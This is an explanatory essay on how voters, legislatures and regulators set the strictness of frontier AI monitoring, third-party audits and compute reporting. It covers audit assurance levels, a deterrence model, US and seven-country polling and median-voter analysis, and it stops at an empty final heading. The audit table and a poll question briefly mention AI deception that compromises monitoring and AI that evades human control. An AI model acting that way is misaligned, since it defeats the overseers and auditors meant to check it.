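# How voters and legislatures decide how strictly to enforce monitoring, auditing and compute reporting for frontier AI

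## What is being decided: the parts of a strict or lenient rule

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write, program, analyse and increasingly act on a user's behalf, and few companies have the money to build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, the developer's revenue, or both. Governments take an interest because criminals can misuse the models, thieves can copy them, and the models can behave in ways their developers did not intend.

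Three duties recur in laws and proposals on frontier AI: monitoring the models, admitting outside auditors and reporting computing power. A legislature can write any of these so that it changes a developer's conduct a great deal or hardly at all. The strictness of a rule is the size of that change. Voters, elected officials, regulators and judges all help decide how strict a rule is, mostly by deciding one part of it at a time.

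### The three duties

Monitoring is the ongoing observation of a developer's models, safety practices and incidents, either by a regulator or by the developer under a legal duty. Under such a duty, a company that learns a customer used its model to break into a hospital's network might have fifteen days to send the regulator an account of what happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists what the drafters of such a reporting system have to specify: which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives it. The report advises starting with a narrow list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have produced so many trivial reports that the serious ones were hard to find.

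In a third-party audit, an independent body examines a developer's safety practices or models. For example, a rule might require a company to give an outside firm access to a model and the company's safety records before release, so the firm can check whether the company ran the tests it describes. Publication alone can't replace an audit because much of the relevant material is confidential.

Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about training runs or computing clusters above a stated size. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. A company planning a run of more than 10^26 operations might have to notify an agency beforehand and name the data centre. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform that many. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim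 and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators would start with chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas AI chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and thousands of them in one place are hard to hide. Cloud companies also bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator can check a developer's figure against their records. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a government file of such figures would attract commercial and foreign spies.

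### Who is covered

A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a model or its developer falls under the law. The two most common values are 10^25 and 10^26. A lower threshold covers more models, and a fixed threshold covers more every year as computing gets cheaper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes a threshold that rises over time, so that it covers only a small number of systems.

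Compute is a practical trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training and so know in advance whether the law will apply. Test results come only after training, and the number of users only after release. But compute works much less well as a measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that improved through new training methods and longer computation when answering. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

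Training compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier point. The answer can determine whether the law covers a model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit the ambiguity to stay just under the threshold. They would rather have the law cover companies, for instance those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of using company size as a test, because it can miss a small laboratory with a powerful model and include a large firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. A threshold based on AI spending avoids the second problem but not the first. Bommasani and colleagues think training compute, if a legislature uses it at all, works best as an easy first filter for choosing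 which developers to examine more closely.

### What the duty requires

A statute that requires "an annual independent audit" leaves most of the audit's strictness undecided. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long the auditor stays, what the auditor may see and what a dishonest company could still conceal. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

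| Level | Duration | Typical access | What can still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Use of the model through its software interface; a limited set of internal documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Partial access to the model's internals; test logs and compute records; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
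| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Higher levels require more independence from the auditor as well as more access. AAL-1 requires standard disclosures of conflicts of interest, while AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the company under audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable and put AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. By that estimate, no auditor could meet a legal requirement for the top level if it took effect right away.

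Audit frequency matters because developers constantly change their systems. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so if audits are yearly, nobody outside the company knows for long stretches whether the last finding still holds. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep reviews with new checks after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

None of this, even the most expensive audit, costs much compared with a frontier system, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Delay probably matters more. If a release has to wait for the auditors, the developer loses weeks of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival.

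### When a developer complies

Take a developer that cares only about profit. Let *k* be its yearly cost of compliance, including delay. Let *p* be the probability that the authorities find and punish a breach, and *F* the penalty. Customers and investors may also hear of the breach, with probability *q*, and the developer then loses business worth *L*. If it would earn *V* before any of this, compliance leaves it with *V* − *k*, and a breach leaves it on average with *V* − *pF* − *qL*. Compliance is therefore the more profitable course when

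*k* < *pF* + *qL*.

The term *pF* is the expected penalty and *qL* is the expected commercial loss. *V* no longer appears, so a rich developer has no more reason to comply than a poor one unless it has more business to lose. This reasoning is standard in law and economics. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a paper on data markets, credits the underlying idea to Gary Becker (1968) and to Polinsky and Shavell (2000).

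Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply a version of the condition to Indian data-protection law, using a single probability for both kinds of loss. They assume a compliance cost of 100 million rupees, a fine of 2.5 billion, a reputational loss of 1 billion and a 15 per cent chance that a data breach both occurs and comes to light. Not complying therefore costs an average of 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of compliance, and compliance would still be cheaper if the probability were 3 per cent. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. This conclusion follows from their assumption that fines are large relative to compliance costs. If compliance meant a long delay to a frontier developer's main product, the fine could also be too small to deter a violation.

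A large fine can deter less than a small one. For example, a hypothetical developer saves $20 million a year by skipping the audits and monitoring that the law requires, and would lose $40 million in contracts if exposed.

- In country A the fine is $500 million. The agency has so few staff that a developer faces a 4 per cent chance of inspection in any year, and an inspection uncovers the breach half the time. The probability of punishment is 2 per cent, and the expected loss is 0.02 × ($500 million + $40 million) = $10.8 million. The developer breaks the law.
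- In country B the fine is $60 million. The agency inspects every developer every year, again with a one-in-two chance of uncovering the breach. The expected loss is 0.5 × ($60 million + $40 million) = $50 million. The developer complies.

Country A could repair its law by doubling the inspections or by nearly doubling the fine, to more than $960 million. A legislature can raise the fine without hiring anyone, but a company cannot pay more than it has, and officials hesitate to impose ruinous sums. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that regulators find it hard to justify stringent penalties for an isolated failure, because no system of governance can prevent every one.

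Repeated audits are also more likely to catch a defect than a single audit. In another of Darapaneni and colleagues' illustrations, an auditor samples 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a defect in a sampled control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a given defect is 32 per cent in one audit and about 69 per cent over three yearly audits.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models regulation on the assumption that AI providers maximise expected utility, but acknowledges that actual providers may be averse to risk, reason imperfectly or coordinate with one another. A cautious board might obey the law in country A for fear of the $500 million, while a board that treats a 2 per cent chance as zero might ignore the law for a much smaller gain.

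### Strict on paper, weak in effect

No single body controls all the terms of the condition. Voters choose the people who set them, but set almost none directly except in places that put laws to a popular vote.

| Part of the rule | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | The legislature writes the threshold; an agency may have power to update it; courts settle disputed readings |
| What developers must do, and how often | The legislature in outline, the agency in detailed rules and guidance |
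| The auditor's independence and access | The legislature or agency; where they are silent, the developer's contract with the auditor |
| The chance of discovery | The agency, through its inspections, with help from auditors and whistleblowers |
| The penalty | The legislature fixes the maximum; the agency or prosecutor decides what to seek; courts decide what to impose |
| The enforcer's budget and legal powers | The legislature and the executive, which often also appoints the agency's head |

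Different bodies control these parts, so a law can be strictly worded and still have little effect. The problem can start with deciding which companies the law covers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning about rules that let each company decide whether it is covered. Companies can conclude that they are not, an outcome known as null compliance. They can avoid rules based on training compute in the same way unless someone outside the company can check how much compute they used. Sastry and colleagues observe that authorities can penalise a violation only if they know it occurred.

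Reporting duties also have a poor record. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work best where the reporter also wants the problem solved, so it will probably work less well for incidents that would embarrass a developer. The estimated cost of administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents at the responsible American agency is billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are likely far greater. Darapaneni and colleagues' analysis finds that an under-resourced regulator leads to non-compliance even when the statute is well drafted. Inspectors' own incentives can lower *p* further.

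Regulators' guidance can soften a duty after the legislature has passed it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, regulators often state or imply that a firm that followed their guidance need only correct the failure for the future. This reduces an apparently absolute duty to something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. For a developer that has followed the guidance, *F* is close to zero, whatever the statutory maximum.

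Conversely, a disclosure law with modest fines may still deter lapses if it raises *q*, the chance that customers and investors learn of them. Bommasani and colleagues hope that publishing and verifying safety practices would set off a "race to the top" among developers. That depends on buyers being willing to switch. Where they are not, *L* is small and disclosure adds little deterrence beyond the fine.

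A high rate of compliance is weak evidence that a law is strict, because the standard may be undemanding or aimed at the wrong thing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* warns that a rule can correctly separate compliant from non-compliant providers and still miss what the regulator cares about. An absence of fines is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the developer obeys, as in country B, or that nobody checks for violations, as in most years in country A.

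## What the public says it wants

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want outside checks on powerful AI systems, but those majorities shrink when a question includes an argument against the checks. Pollsters have mostly not asked about the details that determine how strict a rule is, such as the number of inspections or the size of the fine.

### Surveys on testing, audits and disclosure

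The questions in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) come closest to the duties in frontier AI laws. Verasight, a polling company, paid for the survey itself and questioned 1,690 US adults in June 2026. Of these, 89 per cent supported making companies have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 53 per cent supported it strongly. The same share, 89 per cent, supported compulsory publication of safety-test results, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

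The University of Maryland uses a slower method. Respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps have reviewed, and only then give a verdict. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives results for 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, next to those from March 2024:

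- 79 per cent wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use (81 per cent in 2024);
- 78 per cent wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use and make companies fix any problems (77 per cent in 2024);
- 74 per cent wanted companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained a program (72 per cent in 2024).

Opinion hardly changed in almost a year and a half. But these questions were about AI that makes decisions about people's medical care, loans or jobs, and the proposed test would check for bias, breaches of regulations and security flaws. Much of that software is too small for a law on frontier models to cover.

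Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that works to keep the United States ahead in technology, to survey American adults. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9 per cent would reduce the rules to speed up development. Gallup did not specify which rules. When it asked who should test AI systems before release, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent the company itself. Outside auditors therefore seem more popular than government inspectors.

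*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, covers two waves of a more general survey. In February and March 2026, 65 per cent of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July the figure was 68 per cent of 1,320 adults, most of them the same people, and the difference is within the margin of error. About 8 per cent thought the government had done too much. Of the 84 people in the first wave who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little.

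Most of these surveys cover all adults, including many who do not vote, but this probably does not inflate support for regulation. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), which covers 2,840 registered voters, found that those who vote favour government regulation of AI more than those who do not. This does not show whether the issue changes how anyone votes.

None of these results cover compute reporting. The closest is Maryland's question about training, which mainly concerns the data a company used. A legislator therefore cannot learn from these surveys whether voters would support a requirement to report a training run of 10^26 operations.

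### When the question includes a cost

Verasight's respondents saw no argument against the three rules and had no "not sure" option. Another proposal in the full questionnaire, published in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), shows how easily people give their support in this format. Half the sample read about an unnamed senator's bill to make AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund, a far more drastic step than an audit, and 69 per cent supported it. The other half were told that the sponsor was Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left, and 64 per cent supported it. Support for independent review was well above both figures, at 89 per cent, but a voter who ticks "support" here may not have thought about the policy's drawbacks.

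Polls can also suffer from agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents, especially those with no firm view, to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stronger regulation, used both bare statements and balanced questions in a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows 82 to 86 per cent agreement with each of three bare statements, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. When AIPI included critics' warning that government safety testing could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over companies, 59 per cent supported the testing. With a similar warning about red tape, 65 per cent supported a formal safety review before release.

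Support was 17 to 27 points lower on the questions with arguments. Most of the difference came from open opposition, which was 19 to 23 per cent on those questions and 6 to 8 per cent on the others. But the proposals also differed, and some people who want an off switch may not want the government to do the testing. To measure the effect of the arguments alone, a pollster would have to give the same proposal to two random halves of a sample and show the arguments to only one half. None of these surveys did that for an AI safety rule.

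| Survey | Proposal | Cost or objection in the question | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent review before deployment | None | 89% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Federal power to block a risky system | None | 80% |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | Keep safety and security rules | Slower development | 80% |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Government test before use | Detailed arguments against | 79% |
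| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Government audits of programs in use | Detailed arguments against | 78% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Government safety testing | Government influence, slower development | 59% |

The "not sure" option, which AIPI offered and 15 to 18 per cent of its respondents chose, explains part of the spread. Among those who gave an opinion, 77 per cent supported formal review and 72 per cent supported government testing. These shares are 12 to 17 points below Verasight's 89 per cent and close to the Maryland results.

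Between 59 and 69 per cent of Maryland's respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, while 77 to 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. At least a third must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing. Some of them were probably weighing the case carefully, and others may just have been agreeable. Nearly four in five respondents still chose regulation at the end.

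The form of the question seems to affect these results more than the sponsor does. AIPI is an advocacy group and can influence a result through its choice of topics and words, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but it found less support than Verasight, which has no obvious stake in the matter. The Special Competitive Studies Project, whose mission is American leadership in technology, co-sponsored a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents put rules ahead of speed.

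The downsides in these questions are all rather distant from respondents. "Slower innovation" affects the country or the industry, and a respondent can accept it without giving anything up. The same is true of a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, in which 80 per cent put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation and 19 per cent chose innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Respondents might answer differently if asked about taxes to pay for inspectors, or a six-month wait for a better medical tool.

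### What respondents know about the rules

Many people say they don't know when a poll gives them that option. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 30 per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic and 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Thirty-five per cent were unsure who should generally have the final say in such disputes. In the first wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 33 per cent did not know whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation, though almost everyone had an opinion on whether the government had done enough.

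Some of those opinions are hard to interpret. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 12 per cent of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too much to regulate it, compared with 4 per cent of those who expected a very positive effect. The pessimists who gave that answer may distrust government in general, or may have thought the question was about government support for AI.

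General questions can show that people want somebody to check these systems, but not how thorough the check should be. 89 per cent of Verasight's respondents supported wording that would fit both the lightest of the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe and one that takes years.

More precise questions would not always help. If a pollster asked whether the maximum fine should be $60 million or $500 million, many people would presumably choose the larger sum as the tougher option. Few would probably realize during a survey that the law with the larger fine may be weaker if its inspections are rare. Questions about delay are easier to answer, such as whether a new model should wait three months for an audit.

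In practice, legislators learn that voters want safety, then settle the technical terms with experts, many of whom work for the AI companies. Voters are wary of those companies, but wariness doesn't help them spot a weak definition in a bill. In Verasight's survey, 43 per cent thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

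### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made respondents choose between rules instead of approving them one by one. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

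- the purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and also rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

In this design, called a conjoint experiment, a computer combines the features at random, so safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to involve governments or international rules. If people choose safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason, because the other features average out. The same calculation works for each feature. Agreement bias can't distort the choices, since nobody can pick both proposals. Carelessness mostly adds noise, because although respondents picked the first proposal 56 per cent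 of the time, each feature was equally likely to appear in either proposal.

Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They favored government authorities over technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules over national ones by about the same margin.

The 12-point gap and the 80 to 19 split in the Fox News poll measure different things. In about 43 per cent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could not choose between purposes. Where the purposes differed, the gap implies that people chose safety about 61 per cent of the time, or about 65 per cent among American respondents alone. Even the American figure is well below 80 per cent, perhaps because respondents had two other features to consider and had just read about the benefits of AI as well as its risks.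 It also measures how often respondents chose safety, which may differ from the share of people who prefer it.

The ratings varied even less. The regression results imply an average of about 4.5 for the least popular combination (innovation, firms, national) and about 4.8 for the most popular (safety, government, international), both above the midpoint of 4. People seem to like the idea of regulating AI in almost any form, which is another reason not to treat broad approval as a demand for strict rules.

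Results differ greatly between countries, which the averages do not show. The table gives differences in percentage points, and a positive number means that respondents chose proposals with the first feature more often than those with the second. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
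|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The preference for safety is strong in the three richest countries surveyed and close to zero in China and India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth from technology. The Indian estimate is also imprecise, because the sample included few people with little education and the survey weights count some of them more than 17 times. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries.

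Within countries, people who see AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expect it to harm them personally, prefer safety more strongly. Left–right ideology makes little difference. If perceived risk drives this preference, it is probably less stable than one rooted in ideology, because it could change as people gain experience of AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and self-regulation, is out of line with what Americans want. But their respondents did not judge any actual law, and the experiment did not cover audits of frontier models. A regulation meant to ensure "safety" may require frequent inspections or none. The preference for governments over firms also varied by subject. It was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but respondents had no clear preference in the workplace. It is hard to say which of these subjects would be the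 best guide to opinion on an AI laboratory.

The experiment also compared 1,632 elite respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, while its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. Politicians and senior officials mostly come from the elite group, so they might want public authority over AI but worry more than their voters about slowing it down.

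Where the elite respondents live may explain part of this gap. About 48 per cent of the Indian sample and 35 per cent of the Chinese sample had high incomes by national standards, compared with about 13 per cent in Britain, Germany and the United States. India and China therefore probably supplied much of the elite group, and respondents there had the weakest preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the comparison as exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

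### What officials think

Direct evidence on officials is older and comes from local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, report surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose most among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues link the change to the new attention to AI but cannot rule out other causes.

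Support was again lower for the more specific policy. Over the two years, 72 per cent of officials thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Only 52 per cent thought it would benefit from bias audits for AI used in hiring, the item closest to a third-party audit. The two parties expected AI to have similar effects but differed more over what to do about them.

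These figures predate most of the debate over frontier AI laws. Of the officials surveyed, 57 per cent thought their own government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54 per cent did not feel well enough informed to make such decisions. Hatz and colleagues did not survey state legislators or members of Congress, who write the laws that cover frontier developers.

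## What a majority vote would choose

Most Americans in these polls want some regulation of powerful AI, but they disagree about how much, and a law has to settle on one amount. Suppose voters chose that amount by majority vote, and every possible rule could be placed on one scale from lenient to strict. A theorem from the 1940s predicts what they would choose. Real decisions about AI break several of the theorem's conditions, but it is useful for seeing which voters' interests affect the result of a majority vote and which don't.

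### The median voter theorem

The British economist Duncan Black published the theorem in 1948. He considered a committee that votes on motions two at a time. A motion that beats every other motion in these votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. There can be at most one, as Vlek notes in *Duncan Black*, because two would each have to beat the other.

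Sometimes no option would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Black proved that such an option, called a Condorcet winner, always exists if the options lie on a single line and voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, someone who most wants yearly audits prefers monthly audits to weekly ones. The Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on the stricter side as on the more lenient side.

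For example, five voters want 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10 inspections a year, so the median voter wants 2. If someone proposes a higher number, the voters who want 0, 1 and 2 vote for 2, because the higher number is further from what they want. If someone proposes a lower number, the voters who want 2, 6 and 10 vote for 2 for the same reason. The same argument works for any odd number of voters, so no alternative beats the median voter's favourite. The argument requires that every vote counts equally, that people vote for the option they prefer, and that anyone can put any alternative to a vote.

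*The Median Voter Model* (Congleton, 2002) distinguishes a weak form of the theorem, in which the median voter is always on the winning side, from a strong form, in which the median voter gets exactly what he or she wants. If the five voters can only choose between 6 inspections and 10, the median voter, who wants 2, is on the winning side but gets 6.

Voters mostly elect politicians rather than vote on rules. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) applies economic reasoning to parties that compete for votes. In the simplest model of this kind, two parties care only about winning, and each voter supports the party whose platform is closer to their own position. The party closer to the median voter wins, so both move towards the median until their platforms are the same.

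Real parties don't converge on the median voter's position. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, points out that when a seat in Congress changes party, the new member's voting record can differ enormously from the old one's. He lists more than a dozen assumptions behind the prediction of convergence, including a single round of voting and voters who know exactly where the candidates stand, and argues that breaking almost any of them will keep the parties apart. Primaries, for example, add a second round of voting. In a model by Anthony McGann that Grofman describes, voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1 and sort themselves into two parties, with medians at 1/4 and 3/4. If each party nominates a candidate at its own median, the voter at 1/2 has to choose between a rule that is too lenient and one that is too strict.

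This should matter less for AI than for most issues, because the two parties' voters want similar AI policies. But a candidate who wins a primary for other reasons may still hold an unusual position on AI.

The theorem has done better in studies of what governments do. Congleton cites research in which a single dimension explained 80 to 90 per cent of recorded votes in Congress, and other work in which the median voter's preferences explained federal, state and local spending. He considers the model reliable where the median voter plausibly understands the policy and cares about it. The median voter is probably more likely to meet both conditions on school spending than on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

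### A worked example

The following electorates are illustrations with invented numbers. Each voter *i* has the utility

*U* = −*c*·*s* − *p*·*L*·exp(−*k*·*s*),

where *s* is the strictness of the rule, *c* is what each unit of strictness costs the voter, *p* is the risk of an accident without regulation, *L* is the voter's loss if one happens, and *k* is the rule's effectiveness. The cost might be a higher price or a longer wait for a useful product. The second term is the expected harm, which shrinks as the rule gets stricter.

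An extra unit of strictness costs the voter *c* and prevents harm worth about *k*·*p*·*L*·exp(−*k*·*s*). The voter wants a stricter rule until the two are equal, at

*s** = (1/*k*)·ln(*k*·*p*·*L*/*c*),

or wants no rule at all if the formula gives a negative number. Each further unit prevents less harm than the last and costs the same, so utility rises to one peak and then falls, as Black's theorem requires. Congleton uses the same reasoning for environmental rules. His median voter weighs a cleaner environment against the effect of stricter regulation on national income, of which the voter receives a fixed share.

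Let *k* = 1 and *p* = 0.01, and take two electorates of three voters.

| Electorate | What the three voters want | Majority's choice | Highest total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses differ: *L* = 200, 500 and 2,000; *c* = 1 for all | 0.69, 1.61 and 3.00 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| Costs differ: *c* = 0.5, 1 and 6; *L* = 500 for all | 2.30, 1.61 and 0 | 1.61 | 0.69 |

In the first electorate, the majority chooses too lenient a rule. A rule set at 1.61 leaves a fifth of the original risk, while one set at 2.20 would leave a ninth. The voter with the most to lose would gain 1.19 from the stricter rule, and the other two would together lose 0.55. That voter could pay the others to accept the stricter rule and still come out ahead, but voting provides no way to arrange the payment. Congleton describes this as a general weakness of majority rule, which doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

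The majority's mistake is fairly small here. The three voters' combined losses, including the cost of the rule, are 10.2 under the majority's rule, compared with 9.6 under the best rule and 27 without regulation.

In the second electorate, the majority chooses a rule so strict that the three voters are slightly worse off overall than with no rule. Their combined losses are 15.0 with no rule, 12.7 with the best rule and 15.1 with the majority's rule. Under the majority's rule, the voter who bears most of the cost loses slightly more than the other two gain.

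If *p* and *k* are the same for everyone, the majority under-regulates when the median voter's ratio of loss to cost, *L*/*c*, is lower than the ratio of everyone's total loss to everyone's total cost, as in the first electorate (500 against 900). It over-regulates when the median voter's ratio is higher, as in the second (500 against 200). Majorities therefore tend to under-regulate when a minority would suffer most of the harm and to over-regulate when a minority bears most of the cost. This assumes that one can add up different people's gains and losses, for instance in money.

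Frontier AI could fit either case. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, the harm falls mainly on patients, and most voters may care too little about it. A disaster that hit everyone equally would be closer to the case of the second electorate, particularly if the burden of regulation fell on a few investors and employees. More people bear that burden if developers pass their costs on to customers, or if a delay keeps a useful medical tool from many patients.

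The majority's choice does not depend on how extreme the most worried voter's fears are. If that voter in the first electorate expected a loss of 20,000 instead of 2,000, the majority would still choose 1.61, while the level with the highest total utility would rise to 4.23. The choice depends heavily on what the median voter believes. If the median voter thought the risk was 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, they would want no rule, and at 5 per cent they would want 3.22. Congleton argues that uninformed voters still get what they want on average if their mistakes cancel out. If most of them are wrong in the same direction, the majority gets a policy that serves its interests badly.

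### A poll with three head-to-head choices

A pollster looking for a Condorcet winner has to compare the options in pairs. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) does this for three approaches to advanced AI, using the same June survey of likely voters. The first leaves AI systems unregulated and makes users solely responsible for illegal acts. The second requires developers to build in safety and security measures against extreme risks, such as the use of AI to make bioweapons. The third bans systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The table gives percentages of respondents, and the rest were not sure.

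| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards or a ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

Standards beat both alternatives, which makes them the Condorcet winner. The undecided could not have changed this, and even if all of them had sided with a ban, standards would have beaten it by about two to one. The three options rank in the same order in every party group, with no sign of a cycle.

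The results also suggest which way the middle group leans. If everyone's preferences were single-peaked, with standards between the other two options, the 21 per cent who chose a ban over standards would also choose a ban over no regulation. That leaves about 42 per cent who rank standards first and a ban second, and about 9 per cent who rank standards first and no regulation second. These figures are rough, because different people may have been unsure on different questions. The AI Policy Institute itself thinks that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry.

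The poll may be biased, because the institute is an advocacy group and wrote the questions itself. The respondents also came from online panels that people sign up for, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points does not cover any differences between these people and other voters. The institute says YouGov, a larger polling company, got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. A bias large enough to reverse a 45-point lead seems unlikely, though a smaller one is quite possible.

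The wording is probably a bigger problem. In the questionnaire that the AI Policy Institute published, the three central questions mention bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but no drawback of standards, such as slower development. The institute nevertheless says that these questions included the counterargument to regulation. The option without regulation is also extreme, since many opponents of new AI laws would still hold developers responsible under existing ones.

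Three options can also show only roughly how strict voters want the rules to be, since "standards" could mean a short checklist or permanent inspectors. Two other survey questions help a little. Respondents preferred required government review before release to voluntary review by 65 to 22, and standards set by the government to standards set by companies by 62 to 24. If these answers are reliable, the median voter wants at least a compulsory review. The survey didn't ask respondents to choose between a compulsory review and a stricter one, so it doesn't show how much further, short of a ban, the median voter would go.

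The result was much closer when the AI Policy Institute asked about local data centres. Voters preferred regulated data centres to unregulated ones by 73 per cent to 6, but preferred them to a ban by only 47 to 38, and the 15 per cent who were unsure could have reversed that result. Voters also preferred a ban to unregulated data centres by 57 to 21. Support for a ban was 19 points higher when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules than when it was a regulated one. A government that offered only a ban or unregulated data centres could claim a popular mandate for the ban, although more voters preferred regulated data centres to a ban than the reverse.

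### Where the theorem fails

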